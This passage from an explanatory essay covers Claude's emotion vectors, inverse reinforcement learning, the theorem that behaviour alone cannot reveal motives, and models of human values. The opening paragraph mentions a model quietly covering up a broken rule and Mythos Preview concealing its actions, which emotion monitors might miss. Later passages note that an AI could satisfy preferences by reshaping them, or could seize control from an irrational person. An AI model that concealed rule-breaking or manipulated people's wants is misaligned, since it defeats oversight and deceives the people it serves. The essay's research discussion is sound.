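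The dispute matters for safety because Sofroniew and colleagues suggest monitoring models for strong activity in vectors such as "desperate". If Peiris is right, such a monitor could miss dangerous situations that people don't describe in emotional terms, such as a model quietly covering up a broken rule. Peiris proposes checking whether the emotion vectors were active in cases where Mythos Preview concealed what it had done.

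Goldenberg and Gross object to calling these patterns emotions. In people, brain activity during fear varies from one occasion to the next, so they think a consistent fear vector looks more like the learned meaning of a word. Their conclusion is reasonable, but the consistency comes partly from the method, since averaging 1,200 stories gives a single vector however much the stories differ. They also point out that the model's processing keeps the same structure whichever vector is active, so the model doesn't meet their standard for having emotions.

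Sofroniew's team uses the term "functional emotions" for behaviour that resembles that of a person feeling an emotion and is partly caused by the model's emotion concepts. They state that functional emotions don't imply subjective experience. Their experiments support the claim that emotion concepts influence Claude's behaviour, but don't show whether Claude feels anything.

### What a vector reveals about a user

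The experiments also don't show that Claude has an accurate picture of the person it is talking to. The researchers derived the vectors from stories Claude wrote, so the "afraid" vector captures what Claude associates with fear. In the checks on dosage and on the two speakers, the researchers compared the vectors with what they expected someone to feel, not with what any user reported.

In a second version of the painkiller prompt, the user feels great, has no more pain and asks for help getting more Tylenol. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams made the "terrified" vector more active, even during the user's cheerful message. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret this as the model's assessment of the situation. That assessment is the right basis for a helpful reply, but it would misdescribe how the user feels.

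The same could happen with the woman who has refused nine screening invitations. If she writes that nothing in particular puts her off and the "afraid" vector becomes active, the model may have detected her fear. The vector could also be active because the model has learned that people who avoid cancer tests are often afraid, or because it is preparing a worried reply. Even if she is afraid, neither the vector nor an emotion label would show what she fears.

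## Why behaviour alone does not reveal motives

If neither an emotion label nor a model's activations show why the woman avoids screening, an adviser could look at what she does. She has made real choices, declining nine of ten invitations. Economists have long inferred preferences from choices, and computer scientists do something similar with inverse reinforcement learning, a family of algorithms that infer what an agent is trying to achieve from its behaviour.

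Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a formal statement of how good each outcome or action is, and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. According to the 2026 review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they wanted to model how people and animals learn and to give machines goals to pursue. They also argued that a reward function often describes behaviour more briefly than a list of what to do in every situation. A driver who wants to arrive quickly without hitting anything still wants this on an unfamiliar road, where a record of past turns would not help.

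The algorithm needs a rule that connects rewards to behaviour. Early methods assumed that people always choose the best option. Many later ones, including the inverse planning in the *Golden Balls* model, use the softmax rule, under which people are more likely to choose better options but never certain to.

### Any motive fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn without assuming such a rule. They call the process that turns a reward function into behaviour a planner. It includes all of a person's skill, biases and mistakes. In symbols,

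π = p(R)

where R is the reward function, p is the planner and π is the policy, meaning what the person does in every possible situation. An observer sees only π. The problem resembles being told that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to say what the first one is.

Their theorem states that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner turns R into π. The proof uses a planner p that ignores the reward function it receives and always produces π. Then p(R) = π for every R, so the behaviour does not rule out any motive.

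Armstrong and Mindermann also describe three "degenerate" pairs of planner and reward function, which fit any behaviour but explain nothing. For simplicity, suppose a woman declines every invitation:

- **(p_π, 0)** The reward function is zero everywhere and the planner ignores it. She wants nothing and declines automatically.
- **(p_g, R_π)** The reward function gives 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else. The planner is "greedy", which means it picks the action with the highest immediate reward. She wants exactly what she does and never makes a mistake.
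- **(−p_g, −R_π)** The reward function gives −1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward. She hates everything she does and always chooses it anyway.

All three pairs predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching her for longer would not help. The theorem already assumes an observer who knows the whole policy. Researchers knew of milder ambiguities before this. For example, doubling every reward changes no choices, but this is harmless because the order of her preferences stays the same.

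The ambiguity about planners can do a lot of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result about machines that receive corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever a machine does on someone's behalf, its regret (the shortfall from the best it could have done) is at least half the largest possible under some reward function. A machine that knows nothing about the planner can't rule out that reward function.

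### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists face a similar problem, since endlessly many theories fit any set of data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Their argument has four steps:

1. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the behaviour, so a program for any pair that fits is almost a program for the behaviour. No pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
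2. A few lines of code turn a program for the behaviour into any of the three degenerate pairs, so these are all about as simple as a pair can be.
3. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged. A sensible account of what someone wants is therefore about as simple as the account in which they want the exact opposite.
4. An account that people would find reasonable is more complex, because it has to specify how biased the person is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to say why this effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

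The first three steps are proven, assuming a programming language in which a few basic operations are short to write. The fourth is a conjecture and the weakest part of the argument. If the brain contains something like a planner and a reward function, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might contain them too. The reasonable account could then be as simple as the degenerate ones, or slightly simpler. But the problem in the third step would remain, because an adviser would still be choosing between a woman's wish and its opposite on the basis of a few characters of code.

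Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's claim that no description of what is the case can establish what ought to be. They conclude that inferring preferences requires normative assumptions that behaviour alone can't supply, such as what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational.

### Three explanations for nine refusals

The screening case shows how much depends on such assumptions. With two options, the softmax rule becomes

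P(decline) = 1 / (1 + exp(−D))

where D is the net pull towards declining, and the number λ that sets how consistently she chooses is fixed at 1. Solving for D gives

D = ln(P(decline) / P(attend)) = ln(0.9 / 0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

The calculation gives only the net pull, which at least three explanations fit equally well.

| Explanation | Her preference for the test | What the planner does | Net pull towards declining |
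|---|---|---|---|
| She doesn't want the test | −2.2 | Follows her preference | 2.2 |
| She wants it but is afraid | +1.0 | Adds 3.2 towards declining | 3.2 − 1.0 = 2.2 |
| She chooses against her own preference | +2.2 | Reverses her preference | 2.2 |

If she doesn't want the test, an adviser should check that she knows what she is turning down and then accept her decision. If she is afraid, the adviser should try to reduce the fear. Halving it would reduce the net pull to 0.6 and her chance of declining to about 65%. Removing it would reduce that chance to about 27%.

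If she systematically chooses against her preference, persuading her that the test is worthwhile would make her even less likely to go. An adviser that accepted this explanation would interpret every refusal as a sign that she wants to go, and the best way to give her what she wants would be to let someone else decide for her. Armstrong and Mindermann warn of this danger: a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from them.

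This last explanation seems absurd only because of what we assume about people. Nothing in her record of refusals counts against it. The other two are harder to choose between because both are ordinary. The choice also depends on whether her dread of the result is part of what she cares about, and so belongs in the reward function, or stops her from acting on what she cares about, and so belongs in the planner. It is also an open question whether preferences of this kind are values at all.

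More data would make the estimate of 2.2 more precise but would not show which explanation is right. A new situation might not show this either. Suppose the clinic posts her a kit for taking the sample at home, and she uses it. Perhaps the kit frightens her less, or perhaps she never objected to the test and just dislikes clinics. The adviser can tell which from her response only by assuming in advance what the kit changes.

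### When the model of choice is nearly right

Most researchers avoid the theorem by assuming a planner. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out how much ambiguity then remains and what happens if the assumption is slightly wrong. They studied the three standard models of behaviour. In the first, people always choose optimally. The second is the softmax rule, also called Boltzmann rationality. The third is similar to the second, but people also try to keep their behaviour as random as they can without giving up too much of what they want.

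If the softmax model is correct and nothing else changes, the remaining ambiguity is harmless, because an algorithm with unlimited data will find a reward function that ranks every possible way of behaving in the right order. The same is true of the third model. Under the optimal model, the algorithm can learn which behaviour is best but usually not how the alternatives rank.

None of the three guarantees that the reward function will be right in a new environment. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent on a grid with a slippery floor. When it steps right, it is equally likely to land on the square directly to the right, the one above that or the one below it. Suppose one reward function gives 1 point for each of these squares, while another takes away 1 point for the square directly to the right and gives 2 for each of the others. Both give an average of 1 point for stepping right.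 If the rewards on the left are the same with opposite signs, the two reward functions produce identical behaviour. On a dry floor, the agent always lands directly to the right, which earns 1 point under the first reward function and loses 1 under the second.

A clinic visit combines the test with the journey, the waiting room and the chance of meeting a neighbour, so the woman's nine refusals to go reveal little about how she would respond to the test alone. Observing people in several environments can help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that sufficiently varied environments can guarantee that the inferred motives transfer to new ones, but such results require a correct model of how people choose.

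The standard models tolerate some errors. If the aim is only to find the best behaviour, the softmax model still works for people who follow a different rule, as long as they choose the best option more often than any other. If the woman wants the test but is afraid, she doesn't meet this condition, because she chooses the worse option nine times in ten. An algorithm that assumed the softmax rule would infer that she doesn't want the test.

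Other errors can be serious even when tiny. Most models assume a discount factor γ, which determines how quickly future rewards lose weight, and a transition function, which gives the probability of what happens after each action. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all ways of behaving in the same order, to 1, when they differ as much as possible. If either assumption is even slightly wrong, there is no guarantee that the distance between the inferred and true reward functions will be below 0.5.

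These are worst cases, and Skalse and Abate don't show that errors are usually this large. They recommend checking learned reward functions carefully and combining behaviour with other kinds of data. The result still matters for an adviser, because people choose according to what they believe will happen. Suppose the woman believes that the test is agonising, while the algorithm assumes she knows it is mildly uncomfortable. It will then attribute her refusals to a strong dislike of mild discomfort or to indifference about cancer. The algorithm can't easily infer her beliefs by watching her either, because behaviour only partly reveals an agent's picture of the world, according to *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025).

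Misjudging what people notice causes similar mistakes. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) points out that an algorithm that wrongly assumes people notice everything may still find a plausible reward function that fits their behaviour. In the study's driving task, the researchers allowed standard inverse reinforcement learning to explain behaviour with a bonus for driving over ice, so a driver who failed to notice the ice could look like one who enjoyed driving over it.

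### Preferences that change with time

The standard models also assume that people discount the future exponentially, so that a reward t steps away has weight γ^t. Experiments suggest that people's discounting is closer to hyperbolic, with a weight of 1/(1 + kt), which falls steeply at first and then more slowly. Skalse and Abate studied what an observer can infer about such people in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2025).

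In their example, joining a gym costs 1, exercising costs 16, and the benefits afterwards are worth 30. With k = 1, the whole plan looks worthwhile in advance:

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1

Once the person has joined and has to exercise now, it no longer does:

−16 + 30/2 = −1

People with the same reward function can behave differently because they plan differently. Suppose three people each want to join a gym and exercise. A "resolute" person joins and sticks to the plan. A "naive" person joins, then goes home instead of exercising. A "sophisticated" person foresees going home and never joins. An observer might conclude that only the resolute person cares about fitness, though all three value it equally.

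Screening has the same structure, with an unpleasant morning now and a possible benefit years later. A woman who books an appointment and misses it may be naive in this sense, and one who never books may know from experience that she wouldn't go. Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly every environment, even unlimited observation of people who discount in this way leaves too much ambiguity to work out what they would do if they discounted exponentially. An adviser might well want to know what a woman would do in that case, because it is one way of asking what she would choose if the unpleasant morning weighed less in her decision.

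### What people assume about each other

People infer each other's motives all the time, which is the obvious objection to the theorem. A friend who heard about the nine refusals would probably guess fear and would never consider that she loves screening and always chooses against it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but since the theorem applies to people too, they conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from behaviour alone. Inferring motives therefore still requires normative assumptions, and the place to find them is in what people already share.

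The assumptions vary from person to person. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People within one culture also disagree about which choices are rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of survey questions can affect what people say they value. An adviser built on shared assumptions will probably reject the absurd explanations but may still disagree with the woman about whether her fear is a good reason to stay at home.

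Another reply is to examine the person's reasoning as well as their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want to win money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that his cards are better. The two motives are opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, one could read her code to see whether she had estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner.

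This reply goes beyond the theorem, which concerns only behaviour. But the reader of the code must assume that a variable called "chance of winning" means what its name suggests. A human brain has no labelled variables, so an assumption of this kind is much harder to check.

### Speech, regret and signs of emotion

An adviser can also ask the woman why she stays away, listen to how she talks about the test and notice whether she regrets missing it. In practice, this is the most useful reply. Suppose the adviser begins by giving each of the three explanations a probability of one third. She then says she wishes she had gone. Suppose the chance of her saying so is 0.1 if she doesn't want the test and 0.6 under each of the others. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she doesn't want the test is now

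0.1 / (0.1 + 0.6 + 0.6) ≈ 0.08

and each of the others has a probability of about 0.46. Her regret has nearly ruled out one explanation but has done nothing to separate the other two. If she adds that she was too scared to open the letter, fear becomes much more likely.

The theorem still holds, because speaking and crying are also behaviour. A policy covers everything a person does, so for any reward function, some planner produces nine refusals followed by an expression of regret. She might say she wishes she had gone because she thinks the adviser wants to hear it. The numbers 0.1 and 0.6 encode the normative assumption that people usually regret acting against their preferences and usually mean it when they say so. Most people would accept this assumption, which is much weaker than assuming that she always chooses what is best for her.

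The same difficulty arises with stated preferences. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) argues that learning from people's comparisons of a language model's answers also depends on assumptions about cause and effect. It identifies confounding by users' characteristics as one problem. If mostly frightened people ask about screening, for example, a system could mistake what they like to hear for what makes a good answer.

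### Learning biases and rewards together

Researchers can try to learn the planner instead of assuming one, which may do more than avoid errors. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) cites a 2021 finding that human irrationality can help an algorithm infer rewards if the algorithm models it correctly. The paper also describes a method that infers people's rewards and their mistaken beliefs together.

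In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) use examples of behaviour with known rewards to train a neural network to predict the reward function directly from behaviour, without describing the planner. If people in the examples systematically did the opposite of what they wanted, the network could learn to reverse their choices. The method scored close to the maximum on an earlier test of inferring rewards from flawed behaviour, and also inferred the goals of simulated robots from very poor demonstrations.

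Schwarzer and colleagues cite the theorem and supply the missing assumption as data. This works well when the researcher sets the task and so knows the reward. It also requires new behaviour to come from the same kind of source as the examples. For screening, someone would have to record what thousands of women really wanted, and any way of measuring that relies on assumptions. Using what the women said on a calm day, for example, would assume that people know best what they want when they are calm.

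People may also still be finding out what they like. The woman has attended once, so she has little experience of the test. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, studied what an observer can infer from someone who begins by choosing badly and improves. They compared two assumptions about the learner:

- The learner's average shortfall from the best option shrinks towards zero. An observer can then learn which option is best, simply by predicting whatever the learner did last. But no method can guarantee learning how much better it is than the others.
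- The learner follows the softmax rule, and their estimate of each reward gets closer to the truth. An observer who counts how often they choose each option can then also recover the strength of their preferences.

The stronger assumption about how someone learns therefore lets an observer infer more about what they want. An adviser needs to know how strong a preference is, since it has to judge whether the woman's wish to be tested outweighs an unpleasant morning. Both assumptions also require her to improve with experience, and someone who never attends has no experience to learn from.

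### Assumptions absorbed from text

Language models may already have the assumptions that the theorem requires. They learn from novels, letters and arguments in which people explain each other's behaviour, call some of it foolish and describe what they regret. This reply is also consistent with the theorem, because the models rely on people's judgements of what is reasonable, and not only on behaviour in the narrow sense.

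Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tested a version of this idea. Companies often train language models on people's choices between two answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The usual formula is

P(answer 1 preferred) = logistic(β × (r₁ − r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two answers, and logistic(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The number β plays the same role as λ in the screening calculation. Developers normally use one value of β for all choices. Horter and colleagues had a language model estimate the probability D that a cognitive bias had influenced each choice, and then set

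β = logistic(k × (θ − D))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which a choice begins to lose much of its weight, and k determines how sharply it does so. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, for example, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02.

They tested the method on questions designed to produce well-known reasoning errors. In one, people read about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate. Most judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The researchers simulated people who preferred the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. Models trained with the adjusted β chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained in the usual way, and they did no worse on unrelated tasks.

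The experiment supports the idea that a language model can recognise some irrational choices, but it also relied on human labels. The judge's estimates pointed the wrong way for some types of bias, so Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each type to decide whether to reverse the estimates. This is a practical case of the theorem's problem with minus signs. They also explicitly assume that people have true preferences behind the ones they express.

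Unlike Linda's question, the woman's decision may not have a correct answer. The method also couldn't represent a woman who chooses against her own preference. Because β is always between 0 and 1, it can give her refusals almost no weight, but it can't treat them as evidence that she wants the test. This limit is another normative assumption, and a sensible one for an adviser, since it prevents the system from treating a refusal as consent.

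A model relying on assumptions learned from text will probably choose the explanation that fits most people, which for nine refusals may well be fear. But current models judge situations more uniformly than people do, so they may misread a woman who has calmly considered the evidence and decided she would rather not know. An AI adviser could tell her it is assuming she is afraid and ask whether that is right. To learn anything from her answer, it would still have to assume that she knows her own reasons and is willing to give them.

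## What a model of human values would have to represent

Suppose the adviser asks the woman whether fear has kept her away, and she says yes. Her answer shows what moved her to refuse, but not whether the fear is part of what she cares about or gets in the way of it. To tell which, the adviser needs some account of her values.

### Values as a utility function

Economics and much of AI research model a person's values as a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. As in the *Golden Balls* model, the person compares actions by expected utility, the average of the possible outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

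In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions chooses as if they were maximising such a function:

- Completeness: given any two options, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: small changes in probability don't cause sudden jumps in preference.
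- Independence: a preference between A and B stays the same if both come with the same chance of some third outcome.

The adviser can work out the woman's utilities from her choices between gambles. Her best outcome, staying at home without cancer, is assigned a utility of 1, and her worst, a cancer found too late, a utility of 0. The adviser asks her to compare an unpleasant morning at the clinic, without cancer, with a gamble between the best and the worst. If she is indifferent when the gamble has a 99% chance of the best outcome, the unpleasant morning has a utility of 0.99. If the test would remove a 3% risk of a late cancer, going is worth 0.99 and staying at home is worth 0.97, so the adviser should recommend the test. If the risk were 0.5%, staying at home would be worth 0.995, so the adviser should recommend against it.

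A utility function is attractive because a few answers from a person are enough to advise them in situations they have never faced. Even critics of this approach concede its success. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the assumption that people try to satisfy their preferences as the bedrock of modern economics.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. The sample probably overstates how common these practices are, because they chose from papers that cite four well-known works, most of which are about training AI on human feedback.

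### Preferences made on the spot

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from more basic reasons and values. If so, asking differently could produce a different preference.

Lichtenstein and Slovic found this in a classic experiment, reported in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). They gave 173 male students pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two bets pay almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it.

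A utility function predicts that people will ask a higher price for the bet they prefer. But 127 of the students (73%) asked more for the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. Careless answers can't explain the pattern, because 83% never made the opposite reversal. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough for the poor odds. When they choose, they can compare the odds directly.

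The reversals also occurred when 14 students played for real money, and in a later study of casino customers in Las Vegas. One student, whose interview Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, chose the safer bet all three times, but his final prices were 550 points for the riskier bet and 400 for the safer one. Someone could sell him the riskier bet for 550, swap it for the safer one he prefers, and buy that back for 400. He would lose 150 points each time without playing either bet.

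The researchers interviewed 11 of the 14 students and pointed out their inconsistencies. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing how someone could exploit them, and two refused. The interviewer pressed students harder the longer they resisted, and a student could become consistent either by lowering a price or by choosing the other bet. A defender of utility theory could say that the nine who changed were correcting a mistake, but the experiment doesn't show which of the two changes would have matched a student's real preference all along.

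An adviser could run into the same problem. The woman may think about the morning at the clinic if asked whether she would rather go or stay at home, but about the result if asked what a clear result would be worth to her. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that if conversations help to create preferences, satisfying those preferences is not enough. An AI system could score perfectly on preference satisfaction by changing what people want.

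### Options nobody can rank

Even after careful thought, a person may have no preference between two options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option, yet not be indifferent between them. An indifferent person would take whichever option came with an extra $100, whereas this person would still be torn.

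A utility function can't represent two options as neither equal nor ranked, because it gives each option a single number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. One alternative is to give each option a range. If freedom is worth 4 to 9 and security 5 to 8, neither range lies wholly above the other, so the model leaves them unranked. Adding $100 to the security option might raise its range to 5.1 to 8.1, but the model would still leave the two unranked.

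Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a rational person can have incomplete preferences. The usual objection is that gaps like this leave people open to exploitation. Someone might swap security plus $100 for freedom, then swap freedom for security without the $100, and end up $100 poorer. People can avoid this by never accepting an option that is worse than one they have already turned down.

The woman may be in this position if she wants both to catch a cancer early and to live without waiting for bad news. An adviser with a utility function would recommend whichever option scored higher, even by a hundredth of a point. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant would admit that it doesn't know which is better and help the person make an informed choice.

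### What "brave" and "cruel" contain

A ranking also leaves out why someone prefers one option to another. Someone who calls a remark cruel condemns it, but also says that the speaker hurt somebody and either meant to or didn't care. Philosophers call words like "cruel" and "brave" thick concepts because they both describe and evaluate, whereas "better" is thin because it only evaluates. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use beauty, humour and health as examples of thick concepts.

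The reasons behind a preference matter for advice, and a utility function can leave them out. Imagine two women who have each been screened once and don't want to go back. One says the test was painful, and the other says the nurse was cruel. A utility function could assign the same low value to going back for both, but a different nurse would help only the second woman.

Giving cruelty its own weight as a feature, like price or distance, would help, but the model would still have to determine whether the nurse was cruel, which depends on what the nurse intended and noticed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose modelling decisions in three stages. A person evaluates the options under several concepts, weighs these evaluations against each other where possible, and then decides. The researchers suggest that language models could supply approximate meanings for the concepts, because these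 models have learned from text how people use the words. They did not build or test the three-stage model.

### Emotions as evidence of value

Emotions, like choices and rankings, are evidence of what someone values. According to the perceptual theory of emotion, an emotion is an experience of value, much as seeing is an experience of colour. The philosopher Christine Tappolet, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, holds that fear presents something as dangerous. She points out that emotions, like perceptions, arise automatically, can be correct or mistaken, and give people reasons for belief that further evidence can outweigh. Ronald de Sousa instead emphasises attention, arguing that emotions determine which of the countless things a person could notice, infer or do stand out.

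If either is right, an adviser could learn things from the woman's emotions that she would never put in a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a father who wants nothing bad to happen to his daughter and so fears that a fire will hurt her. Someone who saw his fear could infer that he thinks the fire is dangerous and that he cares about her. Similarly, if the woman's dread is worst when she imagines telling her children, she probably cares a lot about how they would take the news.

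The main difficulty is that fear often persists when a person judges that there is no danger. Many people who believe that flying is safe are still afraid of it. Laasik and other philosophers call such emotions recalcitrant.

Recalcitrant emotions, which persist despite a contrary judgement, are a problem for the view that emotions are judgements. On that view, someone who is afraid to step onto a transparent platform over the Grand Canyon, but is sure it will hold, would have to judge it both dangerous and safe. Tappolet compares the fear to an optical illusion, like a straight pencil that looks bent. The philosopher Bennett Helm objects that fearing a platform one judges to be safe is somewhat irrational, unlike seeing a pencil as bent. For Helm, to fear something is to feel that it deserves attention and action, so the fear and the judgement are conflicting commitments.

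Helm's objection is good because recalcitrant fear affects what people do. Hardly anyone acts on an illusion they have seen through, but a woman who thinks the test is harmless may still stay at home out of fear.

### Fears a person disowns

A model that treats emotions as evidence of value has to distinguish fears a person endorses from fears they disown. A mountaineer would want to keep a fear of unstable snow, whereas a nervous flyer would gladly lose their fear of flying. An adviser could ask a person whether they would want their fear to disappear, but the answer is imperfect evidence, since they may want relief from the distress and still think the fear is right.

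The distinction can reverse the advice. In one explanation of her nine refusals, her wish to be tested had a strength of 1.0 and her fear pulled against it with a strength of 3.2. Let e be the share of the fear that she endorses, from 0 to 1. The test's value to her is then

V = 1.0 − 3.2 × e

If she disowns the fear completely, V is 1.0 and the adviser should help her to go. If she endorses all of it, V is −2.2, the same as for a woman who simply doesn't want the test, and the adviser should accept her decision. The advice changes when e is about 0.31. Her refusals look the same whatever e is, so the adviser can't infer e from them. She may also endorse some fears and not others, for example if she thinks it reasonable to dread the result but silly to worry about gossip.

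Whether someone endorses a fear doesn't determine whether it is accurate. A woman might be ashamed of fearing a doctor who really did treat her badly. An adviser therefore has to consider both what she thinks of the fear and whether the danger is real.

| | The danger is real | The danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| **She endorses the fear** | Reduce the danger if possible, and accept her decision | Correct the mistaken belief, then ask again |
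| **She disowns the fear** | Tell her that the fear may be right | Help her to go despite the fear |

Preference models usually don't represent this distinction. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) argues that preferences inferred from behaviour mix values with impulse, addiction and social pressure. Economists have tried to filter out such influences, for instance by ignoring choices people make while addicted or by correcting for bias. But the paper points out that someone must first decide what counts as a bias, and a ranking of preferences can't determine that.

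### Experiences that change what someone values

Asking the woman what she endorses assumes that her present values can settle the question. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some choices they can't. Her best-known real-life example is having a first child. The argument has three steps:

1. People can't know what some experiences will be like for them until they have had them. They therefore can't say in advance how good the outcome would be.
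2. Some of these experiences also change what people care about most.
3. The person therefore has one set of preferences before the experience and another afterwards, and neither has an obvious claim to decide.

Suppose a man rates life without children at 7 and life with a child at 4, but would rate them 3 and 9 if he became a father. Averaging the ratings favours having the child, by 6.5 to 5, but it gives equal weight to the preferences of a father who may never exist. He could ask other parents, but they would judge by the values that parenthood gave them. Paul suggests that people facing such a choice ask instead whether they want to discover who they would become.

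One common fix is to have an AI system aim at what a person would want if better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this where preferences change through learning. If the woman learns that the test takes five minutes and then wants it, her new preference is the better guide. But the father's preferences are not better informed than the childless man's in this sense, because his values themselves have changed. Preferences can also adapt to oppression or addiction, and a system that prioritized whatever people come to want would have to accept those preferences too.

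A cancer diagnosis might change a person's values in a way that a routine test probably wouldn't. A woman who says she would rather not know her diagnosis is therefore partly choosing for her future self, whose priorities she can't yet predict.

### Asking people what they pay attention to

The most developed alternative to rankings is an interview. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) follows the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may want it to be open and to be quiet enough for an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion reflects a value.

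They tested the method on 500 people chosen to represent the US population by age, sex and politics. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and the process had three steps:

1. A chatbot based on GPT-4 asked what the reply should take into account. If someone answered with a slogan, it asked about choices they had made themselves and what they had paid attention to. It then wrote a "values card", a short list of those things, which the participant could edit.
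2. GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one participant's value to another's. Participants said whether the person in the story had become wiser.
3. The researchers joined the values into a "moral graph", with an arrow wherever most participants agreed that one value was wiser than another in a given context. They ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages, which gives a value more credit for beating values that themselves rank highly.

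The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a values card. The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented and 89% thought the graph was fair, even if their own value had not won.

These results are encouraging for such a divisive subject, but they measure only satisfaction. Klingefjord and colleagues did not test whether the cards predicted what people would choose or led to better advice, and they left training a model on the graph for future work. GPT-4 wrote both the cards and the stories, under instructions to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. The researchers acknowledge that this makes the method vulnerable to the model's biases. If people construct their answers during an interview, as the gamblers seem to have done, some participants may have approved of values the chatbot suggested.

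Participants also judged values from other questions to be wise for their own question about as often as values from the same question (38.3% and 38.2% of the time). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values apply in new situations, but the cards may have been so agreeable that people approved of them regardless of the question.

The method can identify disowned fears. A criterion goes on the card only if the person considers paying attention to it part of living well, and few people would say that about a fear they wish they didn't have. But the same rule could exclude very important things, such as avoiding pain. That is a bodily need rather than something people cherish, but an adviser that ignored it would give the woman bad advice.

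### Proposals without tests

Edelman and colleagues want to make such restrictions general. They criticise preference models, but also the newer practice of giving a language model written principles. An AI system told to "be helpful" could give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse, or explain the concepts, and the instruction doesn't say which. They propose "thick models of value", which limit what can count as a value without dictating which values people should have. Such a model could impose one or more of these requirements:

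- A value has to take a certain form, such as a criterion that someone considers part of living well.
- It has to come from a real practice or from a moral situation that someone has faced.
- It has to serve a recognisable purpose, such as helping people live together.
- It has to improve on an earlier value, for example by correcting something that value overlooked.

If a user says they want to be healthy, an assistant built this way might find out that they mean energy and enjoyment, and so not plan everything around helping them live longer. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Their main worked example is the values interview, but its three creators also co-wrote the paper, so it is not independent support for the approach.

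Smart and colleagues look to anthropology, where researchers study values as part of a community's way of life. They draw on David Graeber's idea that value is how people represent the importance of their actions to themselves, in a form that their society recognises. On this view, we can't understand the woman's fear of gossip without knowing what an illness would mean to her neighbours. They don't build a model either. Their review suggests that the idea is hard to measure, because pairs of readers agreed only 53% of the time on whether a paper described values in a thin or a thick way.

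### Where a preference model is enough

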